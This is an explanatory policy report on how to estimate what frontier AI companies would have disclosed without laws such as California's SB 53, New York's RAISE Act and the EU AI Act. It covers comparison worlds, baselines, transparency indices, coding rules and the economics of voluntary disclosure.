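# Estimating what AI companies would have disclosed without legal requirements

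## The question and the disclosure rules it concerns

Several governments now require the companies that build the most capable AI models to disclose how they handle severe risks. The European Union's rules began to apply in 2025 and California's in January 2026, and laws in New York and Illinois take effect in January 2027. These rules are mandates, meaning legal requirements rather than pledges or customs. Many of the companies had already published some of the same information voluntarily for years, so their publications under a mandate do not show how much the mandate changed. Measuring that change requires a comparison with the counterfactual, which is what the companies would have disclosed without a mandate. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, so it can only be estimated.

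Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework shows why it is difficult to estimate what AI companies would have disclosed without legal requirements. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published it on 19 December 2025, thirteen days before California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) made such a document compulsory. The framework describes how the company tests its models for dangerous abilities involving cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, how it guards against sabotage and loss of control, and how it responds to safety incidents. Anthropic wrote in its announcement that much of this "reflects an evolution of practices we've followed for years", and pointed to the Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary safety policy since 2023.

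In one sense, SB 53 caused nearly all of the framework, since Anthropic wrote it to comply. But a good part of its contents was already in the older policy and in the system cards that Anthropic releases with its models (reports on their tests, risks and safeguards). Even the part that legislation caused may not be due to California alone, because Anthropic intends the framework to serve for SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements", and New York's governor signed that state's law on the day the framework came out.

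### What it means for a mandate to cause disclosure

Take one company at one date, and let Y stand for how much it has disclosed, for instance the number of items it has published from a fixed list. Y(with) is the number if the mandate exists. Y(without) is the number for the same company at the same date in a world that lacks the mandate. The causal effect of the mandate is the difference:

effect = Y(with) − Y(without)

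A positive difference is additional disclosure, meaning disclosure that would not have occurred, or not as soon or as fully, without the mandate. Once a law covers a company, researchers can observe only Y(with). Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference, and more data about the same company does not solve it.

The obvious shortcut is to compare the company with its own past. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company published 12 items from a list of 20 in the year before a mandate and 16 in the year after. The rise of 4 equals the effect only if the company would otherwise have stayed at 12. If customers and its own researchers would have pushed it to 15 anyway, the mandate added 1. If it was about to cut back to 9 because rivals were publishing less, the mandate added 7. In general:

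after − before = [Y(with) − Y(without)] + [Y(without) − before]

The first bracket is the mandate's effect, and the second is the change that would have happened without it. The company's own record shows only their sum. A record that doesn't change is just as ambiguous. A company that published 12 items both before and after a law took effect might have withdrawn 3 of them without the law. The retention effect is the part of a mandate's effect that comes from preventing such withdrawals.

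The "before" figure also has practical problems. Companies prepare for laws, as Anthropic's December publication shows, so some of a law's effect can come before its starting date. Other rules may also start at the same time. The digest of existing law that opens the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) mentions a separate duty to post documentation of training data on or before 1 January 2026, the day SB 53 took effect, so a comparison across that date mixes the effects of SB 53 and the separate duty.

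Compliance rates are a worse measure because they contain no information about Y(without). Under SB 53, a developer complies if it includes the required information in a system card. A company whose system cards already included this information can therefore comply fully without changing them, in which case the law's effect on it would be zero. If companies publish only 60% of what a law requires but would have published 10% without it, compliance is poor but the effect is large.

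The effect could also be negative. Researchers at Georgetown's Massive Data Institute warn that disclosure requirements may harden "into a convenient ceiling" where oversight is weak. A company that used to publish more than the law requires might come to treat the requirements as sufficient, which would make Y(with) smaller than Y(without).

### The laws and who receives the information

SB 53 puts its main duties on large frontier developers, which are companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue in the preceding year. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, about five to eight companies meet this definition, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. New York and Illinois adopted the same thresholds. The EU also covers models trained with less computing,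 with basic duties for general-purpose models from 10^23 operations and stricter ones from 10^25, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

The state laws all require two public documents. One is a safety framework, which explains how a company assesses and limits severe risks from its models. The other is a report published with each new or substantially modified model, in which large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and the results. The New York entries below are based on *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The Illinois entries are based on the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, and on Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level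 Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), which compares the three state laws.

| Mandate | Published for anyone to read | Sent to authorities | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | Summary of the content used for training | Technical documentation on request; reports of serious incidents for models with systemic risk | Duties from August 2025; Commission enforcement powers from August 2026 |
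| EU Code of Practice, which companies may sign to show compliance with the Act | Summaries of safety framework and model reports, where needed to assess or limit systemic risk | Full framework and model reports; incident reports within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | July 2025, for signatories |
| California SB 53 | Safety framework; report with each new model; material changes to the framework, with reasons, within 30 days | Summaries of risks from internal use, by default every three months; critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | Signed 29 September 2025; in force 1 January 2026 |
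| New York RAISE Act | Safety framework; report with each new model | Summaries of risks from internal use; incidents within 72 hours, or 24 hours if danger is imminent; ownership statement | Signed 19 December 2025, amended 27 March 2026; in force 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Safety framework; report with each new model; redacted report of a yearly independent audit | As in New York | Signed July 2026; in force 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |

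In the Illinois bill, only the framework and audit requirements have an explicit 2028 start date. The duties to publish model reports and to report incidents have no date of their own, so on a plain reading they begin when the Act generally takes effect, in January 2027. An analyst who codes the whole law as starting in either year will misdate some of its duties.

The split between the second and third columns matters because outsiders can only count what companies publish. Under SB 53, incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use are exempt from public records requests. Earlier drafts would have made assessments of internal-use risk public. Legislators made them confidential to address opponents' concerns, according to *SB 53* (2025), an official analysis of the bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Starting in January 2027, California's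 Office of Emergency Services must summarize the incidents it has reviewed in a yearly report, but the information will be anonymized and aggregated, so nobody will be able to compare one company's reports with its own earlier conduct.

The office had to create its reporting channel because of SB 53, so one would expect companies to be using it to hand over information they had not handed over before. A study based on public documents would miss all of this information. It therefore makes sense to estimate publication and confidential reporting as two separate outcomes. Published documents are also incomplete in places, because SB 53 lets companies redact them to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, provided they describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow.

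Two sets of voluntary pledges preceded the laws. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, promised the White House to report publicly on their systems' capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses. In the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024, which 20 companies eventually signed, developers promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks from their models. Companies kept these promises unevenly, but governments had already asked for disclosure and obtained some before the mandates.

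### Three answers

The most common answer is that the laws codify what the leading companies were already doing. When Anthropic supported the bill, it told the Assembly committee that the requirements would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow", and it named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as having taken similar approaches. Brookings holds much the same view, but says only that the law codifies what major companies "already claim to follow".

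The history of these laws gives that answer some support. CSIS found that the most demanding state bills failed and that the ones that passed mirror industry practice. Legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits from SB 53 and cut its maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. A bill that survives such bargaining tends to contain duties that the companies can accept and often already perform. But this argument applies only to the leading companies. In SB 53, the Legislature found that the major developers had made it a best practice to publish frameworks, and in the same sentence that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient".

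A second answer is that the laws are valuable because they stop companies from quietly dropping what they now disclose. Anthropic holds this view too, and the two answers are compatible. It argued that without SB 53 developers "could face growing incentives to dial back" their safety and disclosure programs in order to compete. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, also counts holding developers to their safety commitments as a benefit of mandated transparency. Anthropic already publishes a good deal, so it benefits when its rivals must do the same, and in its letter it wrote of "a level playing field". That interest is a reason to want other evidence, though it does not make the claim false. If the claim is right, the effect would be small at first and would grow as companies became more tempted to withdraw disclosures,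 so an evaluation of the law's first year could easily miss it.

The third answer is that mandates bring out information no company volunteered. Its best-known source is the expert group that California's governor convened after he vetoed a stricter bill in 2024. The group's report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), found "systemic opacity in key areas" and listed gaps in information about data acquisition, safety and security practices, testing before release, and effects after release. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study of how California should implement SB 53, describes the law as an attempt to generate more evidence about AI risks for future policy.

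Neither work establishes that the law has filled the gaps, since the first predates it and the second, on this point, describes only its purpose. The objections of business groups are perhaps better evidence of what companies would have disclosed without the law. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations told the Assembly committee that quarterly reports on internal use were unnecessary, and that companies should not have to disclose trade secrets or justify redactions. Companies that would have disclosed the same material anyway would have had little reason to object to these requirements. But the groups also objected to the penalties, the whistleblower rules and the revenue threshold, so their opposition to the bill as a whole is weak evidence about disclosure in particular.

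In the notation above, the three answers are different guesses about Y(without). The first is that it roughly equals Y(with), the second that it starts close to Y(with) and then falls, and the third that it was low all along. Different answers could hold for different companies and kinds of disclosure. The first could be true of the existence of a safety framework at Anthropic, the second of the detail in a rival's system cards two years from now, and the third of reports about models that a company uses only internally.

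### What depends on the answer

Members of Congress have a practical interest in this question because several proposals would preempt, or legally override, the state laws. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on a House draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies, and let the federal government block unsafe models.

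A federal law could override the state mandates without imposing a disclosure duty of its own. If the first answer is correct, the public would then lose little information, at least from the leading companies. If the second is correct, the loss would come later, as one company after another revised a policy or shortened a report, and it would be hard to trace back to the federal law. If the third is correct, the loss would be immediate. In all three cases, the legal duty to send confidential reports to state offices would end with the state laws that created it.

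According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), all three states let developers comply through a designated federal standard if it is substantially equivalent, and Illinois also requires that the standard mandate independent audits at least as rigorous as its own. How much a federal replacement must contain to avoid a loss of disclosure again depends on Y(without), considered separately for each duty.

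Legislators who want stronger rules face the same uncertainty. If the leading companies would publish most of what current laws require even without those laws, adding similar requirements will produce little new information from them. Effort would be better spent on checking whether published statements are true, as the Illinois audits are meant to do, or on the developers that publish least. If the current laws have produced a good deal of new information, the case for requiring more is stronger.

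## Choosing the comparison world and the outcome to measure

Y(without), the amount a company would have disclosed without the mandate, is undefined until the analyst describes the world without the mandate and decides how to measure disclosure. Two analysts who agree on every fact about SB 53 can still report different effects if they make these choices differently.

### Three comparison worlds

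The narrowest comparison removes one law and leaves everything else in place. For SB 53, this means California has no such law, but the EU AI Act still applies, signatories of the Code of Practice still have to give the EU's AI Office their frameworks and model reports, and the New York and Illinois laws are still on their way. A wider comparison removes every disclosure mandate for frontier AI, in all jurisdictions, but companies still expect that some legislature might act. The widest comparison removes that expectation too.

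Invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose a company now publishes 16 items from a list of 20.

| World | What still pushes the company to disclose | Items published | Effect measured against this world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual world | Everything | 16 | |
| No SB 53 | EU rules, other states' laws, threat of more laws, customers, reputation | 15 | 1 |
| No disclosure mandate anywhere | Threat of laws, customers, reputation | 12 | 4 |
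| No mandate and no serious prospect of one | Customers, reputation | 8 | 8 |

All three effects are correct. The effect of 1 is what SB 53 adds to the other laws, the effect of 4 is what all the disclosure laws add together, and the effect of 8 also includes what companies disclose because they fear legislation or hope to shape it.

Without SB 53, what companies disclose would depend heavily on what the EU rules make them publish. Signatories of the Code have to publish at most a summary of their frameworks, so a signatory would probably have written a framework without SB 53 but might not have published the whole text. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) noted that seven of the 13 AI companies it scored on disclosure had signed the whole Code, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. xAI had signed part of it and Meta none. Without SB 53, Meta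 would have fewer specific commitments than Anthropic.

The EU rules may also shape what companies write. Google added harmful manipulation to the risks in its safety framework, and Wan and colleagues attribute this to the Code, which lists the same risk. If they are right, Google would have added it without SB 53, but perhaps not without any mandates.

The effects of overlapping laws do not add up. From January 2027, both California and New York will require large developers to publish a safety framework. Take a company that would publish one if either law applied, but not otherwise, and let D stand for the number of frameworks it publishes under a given set of laws:

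D(California and New York) − D(New York only) = 0

D(California and New York) − D(California only) = 0

D(California and New York) − D(neither) = 1

An analyst who evaluated the laws one at a time would conclude that neither had any effect. If Congress relied on that conclusion and preempted both, the framework could disappear. The comparison should therefore match the decision being made. If California is deciding whether to repeal SB 53, the right comparison is a world without SB 53 but with the other laws still in force. For preemption, it is a world without any of the state laws but with the EU rules still in force.

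The estimate also depends on how the law came to be absent. If California repealed SB 53 in 2027, companies would still have the staff, templates and published documents they had prepared for it, and some disclosure would continue out of habit. If the governor had vetoed the bill in September 2025, much of that preparation might never have happened. A veto could also have changed what New York did, since its law ended up with the same thresholds as California's. Most analysts will want to hold the other laws fixed. This is a reasonable simplification, but they should state it.

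The world without any prospect of legislation is the hardest to estimate because there is almost no record of it. Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, the same year companies made their White House pledges, and governments have been discussing AI legislation ever since. No frontier company has written a safety framework when regulation seemed out of the question. An estimate for this world has to rely on judgment and on evidence from other industries, so it should be reported separately from the estimates for the other two.

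### Baselines in official guidance

Government economists face the same problem whenever they estimate the costs and benefits of a rule. In the United States, they follow Circular A-4 from the White House Office of Management and Budget. Under the 2003 version, which the Trump administration reinstated in 2025, an agency compares a proposed rule with a baseline, its best assessment of the world without the rule. The baseline has to allow for changes in the market, other regulations and how well companies comply with them. If several baselines are reasonable and the choice among them would greatly change the result, the agency should consider using more than one.

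The circular also deals with a version of the overlap problem. If an agency's rule only restates duties that a statute already imposes, the rule appears to have no effect when the baseline includes the statute, so the agency should use a baseline from before the statute. The same reasoning supports evaluating the state AI laws as a group as well as one by one.

The British Treasury publishes the Green Book, on appraising proposals before a decision, and the Magenta Book, on evaluating policies afterwards. British appraisers call the part of an outcome that would have happened anyway "deadweight" and the part that would not have happened "additionality". In these terms:

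observed disclosure = deadweight + additional disclosure

If a company publishes 16 items and would have published 12 without any mandate, the deadweight is 12 items and the other 4, a quarter of the total, are additional. If a mandate has made the company publish less, the deadweight is larger than the number of items it publishes, and the additional part is negative.

British appraisers also subtract displacement, a gain in one place at the expense of another. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how AI companies revise their safety frameworks, found a case of displacement at Anthropic. When the company rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2026, it moved its commitments on security audits to a separate compliance document. Someone who looked only at that document would count the commitments as new.

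The European Commission's Better Regulation toolbox, a handbook for its officials, calls for a "no policy change" baseline, which projects how a problem would develop if existing policies continued. For SB 53, this baseline keeps the EU rules in place, which gives the narrow comparison. The baseline also has to be a forecast, because holding the outcome at its last value before the law would only reproduce a before-and-after comparison.

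AI companies' disclosure can change substantially without any mandate. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) reported that the average company's score rose from 37 to 58 out of 100 in about six months, before any of the mandates discussed here applied. If a disclosure law had taken effect in the middle of that period, a comparison with a fixed baseline would have attributed the whole 21-point rise to the law. The baseline can also change as companies' models become more capable. A company whose 2023 model could not carry out long tasks alone had little to report about loss of control, but it might have reported much more in 2026 even without a law.

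An analyst therefore needs to estimate Y(without) for each quarter or model release. The effect at any date is the gap between the actual value and this estimate. Adding up the gaps over a period gives the total effect in item-months, so publishing one item three months earlier counts the same as publishing three items one month earlier.

### Five ways a mandate can change disclosure

A mandate can increase disclosure in one respect and reduce it in another, so a single total may hide most of what happened. It helps to estimate five effects separately.

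A law can lead a company to publish a document it would not otherwise have published. Meta released no technical report for its Llama 4 model, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), an article by members of the Transparency Index team. If a law had made Meta release one, the whole report would have been additional disclosure.

**A law can make a company publish a document earlier.** Google was late with the model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5, and Stanford HAI notes that British lawmakers questioned the company about its public commitments to release them. SB 53 requires a model report no later than the model's release. A similar rule would have brought Google's documents forward without adding any, so its effect would be measured in weeks. The analyst has to check at several dates, because a report published six weeks late would be counted as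 missing in a check at one month but not at two.

Under AB 2013, California's separate law on training data, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all posted documentation, but *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) found that none of it was detailed enough to guarantee the protection of personal data and copyright. A study that only checked whether the documents existed would have counted all three companies as successes.

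**A document or item is not withdrawn (the retention effect).** Companies can usually withdraw a disclosure without deleting anything, by leaving it out when they describe the next model. In the data of Wan and colleagues, OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025, when the index assessed a newer model. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data. Monitoring only for changed or deleted pages would miss both cases. SB 53 requires neither item, so these cases illustrate withdrawal but don't show how much of it a mandate prevents.

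**A document becomes less specific.** SB 53 lets the state seek penalties from a large developer that does not follow its own framework. A precise promise therefore carries a legal risk that a vague one does not, and company lawyers will probably notice. Zhu gives examples of the wording changes to look for from a revision of Google DeepMind's framework. The earlier version set a threshold for models that speed up AI research and gave "2x" as an example of the speed-up, but the next version dropped the number. The revision also replaced a promise that the safety case "will be updated" through adversarial testing with a statement that safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary". These edits do not show that the law was the reason, since competition between companies or a discovery that the old threshold was unworkable could produce the same change.

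Researchers also need to record who receives the information for each of these effects. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes a list of facts about internally used models that companies could put either in public system cards or in private reports to regulators. A company that moved such a fact from its system card to its confidential report for California would tell the public less and the state more. Without a column for the audience, a coder would record this as a loss or as no change, depending on which document they read.

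### Building the record

All these estimates use a table with one row for each combination of company, disclosure item and date. A disclosure item is a specific piece of information that a coder can mark as published or not. Even ten companies, 40 items and 12 quarters make 4,800 rows, so researchers need to settle the coding rules early.

The list of disclosure items should be final before anyone reads the documents, and it should include items that no law requires. A list copied from SB 53 would measure compliance but could not show whether companies cut back on other disclosures. How finely the items are divided also affects the result. Zhu compared successive versions of safety frameworks and measured the share of important changes that a reader could not identify from the company's own account of the revision. The share was 64% when counted by individual commitment and 49% when counted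 by section. Similarly, a fact that the analyst splits into three disclosure items counts three times as much as one left whole.

Researchers need archived copies because companies change their documents. Zhu collected 43 versions of frameworks from 12 developers and stored each with a hash, a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone alters the file. Zhu had to get 14 of the files from the Internet Archive and could not find three known versions. In nine cases, a company had replaced a file with a different text under the same address or version label. Anthropic has also taken down the three earlier versions of its Frontier Compliance Framework, including the December 2025 text that would show what the company published just before SB 53 took effect. Its changelog still describes the revisions, but outsiders can no longer check those descriptions against the earlier versions.

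Two people should code each row without seeing each other's answers. For the 2025 Transparency Index, two researchers independently scored each of 1,300 combinations of company and indicator, and they agreed on 89.4%. Some of that agreement is due to chance, because two scorers who mostly answer "no" will often match by accident. The initial scores averaged about 31 out of 100, and two scorers awarding points at random at that rate would agree on 57% of the combinations (0.31² + 0.69²). The agreement beyond chance is then (0.894 − 0.57) / (1 − 0.57), or about 0.75 on a scale where 1 is perfect. That is good, but the scoring errors could still be as large as a small legal effect.

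Coders disagree most about partial disclosure. Zhu had two more language models code a sample of 50 commitments. The models agreed almost perfectly with the study's final codes on whether a change was important, but agreement fell to about 0.6 on whether the company had announced the change fully, partly or not at all. Researchers often treat 0.667 as the minimum for even tentative conclusions. All the independent coders in the study were language models, so these figures measure how consistently models apply the rules and are weak evidence of whether a careful person would agree. An evaluation of a law should have people code at least a sample.

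The simplest rule for partial disclosure is to code it separately and report every result twice, once with a strict count that treats it as no disclosure and once with a lenient count that treats it as full disclosure. The two results can differ widely, as with Zhu's figure, which is 64% under the strict count and 30% under the lenient one. Readers should know if a law appears to have an effect under only one count.

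One example is Meta's disclosure of its training hardware, an item that covers both the type and the amount. Wan and colleagues print what the company disclosed in both years.

| Field | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Company and model | Meta, Llama 2 70B | Meta, Llama 4 |
| Published text | "16000 NVIDIA A100s" | "7.38M GPU hours of computation on H100-80GB" |
| Type of hardware given | Yes | Yes |
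| Amount of hardware given | Yes | No |
| Code | Full | Partial |
| Strict count | 1 | 0 |
| Lenient count | 1 | 1 |
| Audience | Public | Public |
| Required by SB 53 | No | No |

The 2025 text gives the chips' total running time, but not the length of the training run, which readers would need to work out the number of chips. Meta therefore withdrew the item under the strict count but not under the lenient one. The total running time still helps estimate how much computing the model took, so the coder should credit it under a separate item for that.

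The analyst should record promises to disclose separately from actual disclosures. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) quotes OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which commits the company to publish the scope of its tests, the results and its reasons for releasing a model, with redactions where necessary. That promise needs one row in the data, and whether a particular system card gives those reasons needs another. Merging the two could credit a company with disclosures that it only intended to make.

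A "no" in the table should mean that two searches found nothing. For six companies, the Transparency Index team compared its own search with that of an AI agent. On average, the agent found information the researchers had missed for 13 indicators per company, and missed information they had found for 8. If search tools are better after a law than before it, disclosure will seem to rise even if companies publish nothing new. Searching the archived documents from both periods again with the same tools corrects for this.

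### What the existing indices can contribute

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the longest-running attempt at such a record. Researchers from Stanford and other universities score companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators covering the resources used to build a model, the model itself, and its distribution and use. The average score was 37 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and 41 in December 2025. Much of the fall between the last two figures comes from changes in the index, so it doesn't by itself show that transparency collapsed just before SB 53 took effect, or that Y(without) was low and falling.

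One reason is that the researchers scored a different set of companies. Published scores make it possible to separate this from the rest.

| Group of companies | Year of scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| All 14 companies in the 2024 edition | 2024 | 58 |
| The nine that the researchers scored again in 2025 | 2024 | 55.3 |
| The same nine | 2025 | 49.2 |
| All 13 companies in the 2025 edition | 2025 | 40.7 |

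The average score of the nine companies present in both years fell by about 6 points. The other 11 points of the overall drop occurred because five companies that had averaged about 63 left and Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, which averaged 21.5, joined.

The method of gathering information also changed. In 2023 the researchers searched for public information themselves. In 2024 they asked companies to submit reports, in which the companies disclosed information on an average of 16.6 indicators that they had never made public. This accounts for much of the rise to 58. In 2025 only seven companies submitted reports, and the researchers wrote the other six. The companies that submitted reports averaged 54 and the others 25. Some of this gap reflects a real difference in openness, because the companies that submitted reports also scored higher on six indicators where a company can only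 score by making something public, such as open model weights or a change log. But the gap on those indicators, 4.6 points against 3.5, is much smaller than in the full index.

Two of the nine companies present in both years, Anthropic and Mistral, wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025. Without them, the average fall is only about 2 points. Excluding them may instead understate the fall, because a company that has become more secretive is also more likely to decline to write a report.

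The last change was to the indicators. Wan and colleagues kept only 9 of the 100 unchanged, derived 36 from older ones and wrote 55 new ones. They made several stricter. For example, a company used to earn a point for any clear description of several capabilities, and now has to list those it specifically trained for. Other changes made points easier to get, such as asking for the five largest data sources instead of all of them. Nobody has scored the 2024 documents with the 2025 indicators, so the net effect on the average is unknown. The withdrawals by OpenAI and AI21 Labs were real, as were others in the same data. The index therefore supports the claim that some companies disclosed less in 2025, but not that disclosure fell by 17 points across the industry.

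For a causal estimate, the answers on single indicators are more useful than the totals. Most of the 100 indicators concern matters that the state laws don't cover, such as energy use or the pay of data workers, so a successful law might barely change the total. A few come close to what SB 53 requires. In the 2025 edition, 4 of 13 companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI but not Google or Meta, had tested their model's risks before release and published the results when they released it. Seven companies disclosed the thresholds at which they consider a risk unacceptable. These answers are a usable baseline from the months before SB 53 took effect, and they suggest that the law could increase disclosure more at Google and Meta than at Anthropic and OpenAI. EU law may have influenced the answers, because its duties began during the research, although Wan and colleagues believe that the Code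 had not yet affected the scores. The index also lacks Microsoft, which declined to take part.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index has no data for the period after SB 53 took effect. No 2026 edition had appeared by early December 2026, and the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), still presents the December 2025 results as the latest. Wan and colleagues expect the EU's training-data summaries to raise scores in the next edition. That edition can show this effect only if it keeps the same indicators and method.

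The Summer 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers the months after SB 53 took effect, using evidence gathered up to 3 June. Staff at the institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, compiled material on nine companies for 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew. Average grades ranged from 2.66 for Anthropic to 0.33 for Mistral, on a scale where 4.3 is an A+.

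These grades are poor measures of what a law caused, mainly because they measure safety practices as a whole. They cover safety benchmark results, military work and research quality, so a company could disclose much more without its grade changing. The experts could weigh the indicators as they liked, so a grade can also change because an expert's priorities changed. One indicator is whether a company has signed the EU Code of Practice, so a company can raise its grade by accepting a legal framework even if it publishes nothing new. While grading, the experts also saw a summary of the duties under SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws. The institute says the summary was only for context, but an expert who knows that the law requires a document may give less credit for it than before.

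The evidence behind the grades is more useful. The institute publishes its material for every company and indicator, along with the answers of the five companies that completed its survey. It kept 35 of the 37 indicators from the previous edition. An analyst can use this to find documents and establish what was public by June 2026. The survey answers need a separate label because companies gave them at the institute's request and might not have published them otherwise.

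Neither index can therefore serve as the outcome measure for a study of SB 53, but together they provide many of the items and documents needed to build one. The most reliable approach is to choose the indicators that match the law's requirements, add some that do not, and have the same coders apply the same definitions to archived documents from 2023 onwards.

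## What companies disclosed voluntarily, and why

Most estimates of Y(without) start from what companies published before any law required it. Projecting that record into later years also requires some idea of why companies published. A disclosure that wins customers will probably continue without a law, while one meant to prevent legislation may not.

### The unravelling argument

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently argued that companies have strong incentives to reveal the quality of their products voluntarily, as Hotz and Xiao recount in a later paper. Economists call this the unravelling argument because each company that discloses makes it harder for the others to stay silent.

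Suppose five AI companies have safeguards worth 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 to customers. Customers know these five values but not which company has which. Each company can publish proof of what its safeguards are worth or stay silent, and customers value each silent company's safeguards at the average for all the silent companies.

| Round | Silent companies | Value customers assume for them | Companies that gain by publishing |
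|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20, 40, 60, 80, 100 | 60 | 80 and 100 |
| 2 | 20, 40, 60 | 40 | 60 |
| 3 | 20, 40 | 30 | 40 |
| 4 | 20 | 20 | None |

By the fourth round, customers know the quality of every company, including the one that has published nothing, so they would learn nothing new from a mandate.

Markets often stop well short of full disclosure. Dranove and Jin (2010), in their research review *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, treat the reasons as a central question of the theory. One reason is that publishing can help rivals, a cost that Robert Verrecchia added to the model in 1983. If publishing costs each company in the example 15, the companies at 80 and 100 still publish. So does the company at 60, which keeps 45 after the cost but would be valued at 40 if it stayed silent. The company at 40 would keep only 25 by publishing, so it stays silent and is valued at 30. The process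 stops there, with two companies silent.

Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that companies can also stay silent when publishing is free, as long as customers are unsure whether a company has anything to publish. Suppose there are ten companies, two at each quality level of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, and one in each pair has tested its safeguards. The five untested companies have nothing to publish, and their average quality is 60. If the tested companies at 20 and 40 also stay silent, the seven silent companies average about 51. Customers who judge silent companies by that average will overrate both, so both benefit from silence. Tested companies at 60 or above do better by publishing.

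Tests for dangerous capabilities are a similar case, because outsiders often can't tell whether a company that reports no results ran no tests or disliked what it found. SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments, which removes that ambiguity. Here, outsiders can learn something from a mandate even about a company that publishes no bad results, because they can no longer mistake it for one that ran no tests.

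The argument also assumes that the audience notices, understands and can check what companies publish. If only one customer in ten reads safety reports, the company at 60 gains 2 in the second round instead of 20, so a cost of 3 would keep it silent. If nobody can check the reports, the company at 20 can claim to be at 100, and customers learn nothing from any company's claims.

Customers mostly pay for what an AI model can do, but a biological attack or a large cyberattack would mainly harm people who never bought the product. Even well-informed customers may therefore pay little extra to a company that handles these risks well. Employees, investors and legislators may care more, but their pressure is less regular than market pressure.

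Putting these obstacles together gives a rough prediction for each kind of disclosure.

| Information | What encourages or discourages disclosure | Expected without a law |
|---|---|---|
| What a model can do | Customers want it and can test it themselves | Almost every company |
| Prohibited uses | Cheap to write and protects the company | Almost every company |
| A safety framework | Easy to notice, but its quality is hard to judge | Most leading companies, in varying detail |
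| Results of tests for dangerous capabilities | Outsiders don't know who ran tests; few customers pay for the answer | Mainly companies with good results |
| Training data and computing power | Rivals can use it | Few companies |
| Protection of model weights, the files that make up a trained model | Details can help attackers, and outsiders cannot check | Few companies |
| Risks from models used only internally | Outsiders may not know that the models exist | Hardly any company |

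If this is right, the top rows should best fit the claim that the laws codify existing practice, and the bottom rows the claim that they bring out new information. Hotz and Xiao note more generally that voluntary and mandatory disclosure can lead to different outcomes.

### What companies published after the White House pledges

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest test so far in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They studied 16 companies that had made eight pledges to the White House between July 2023 and July 2024. They divided the pledges into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each worded as an excerpt from the pledges, and judged every company on all 30. A company received a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described.

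The average score was about 53%. OpenAI had the highest, at 83%, and Apple, which joined a year after the first group, had the lowest, at 13%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies received no points for it. (A detailed table in the paper gives 23%. It awards Palantir three points for weight security, although the text counts Palantir among the 11.)

The overall average is somewhat inflated because companies that make no audio or images still received points for the pledge to label AI-generated audio and images. The average for that pledge was 92%. Without its four indicators, the overall average falls to about 47%.

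Some of the indicators match the predictions above.

| What the company had made public by the end of 2024 | Companies, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Its model's capabilities | 16 |
| Uses for which the model is not suitable | 15 |
| Risks to society | 7 |
| Safety evaluations | 5 |
| A program against insider threats to model weights | 1 |

Wang and colleagues attribute the first result to market forces. The five companies that reported safety evaluations were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which are also among the companies with the most to show. The theory would predict this pattern, but it is easy to fit a theory to known results, and nobody designed these indicators to test the theory.

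The theory is more helpful for interpreting scores of zero. Eight companies received no points for rewarding outsiders who report flaws in their AI systems. Wang and colleagues found this surprising, because a company that offers such rewards wants people to know about them. A company that disclosed no rewards probably had no such program. Silence about how a company protects its model weights is much weaker evidence of poor protection, since a company with excellent security also has reason to say little.

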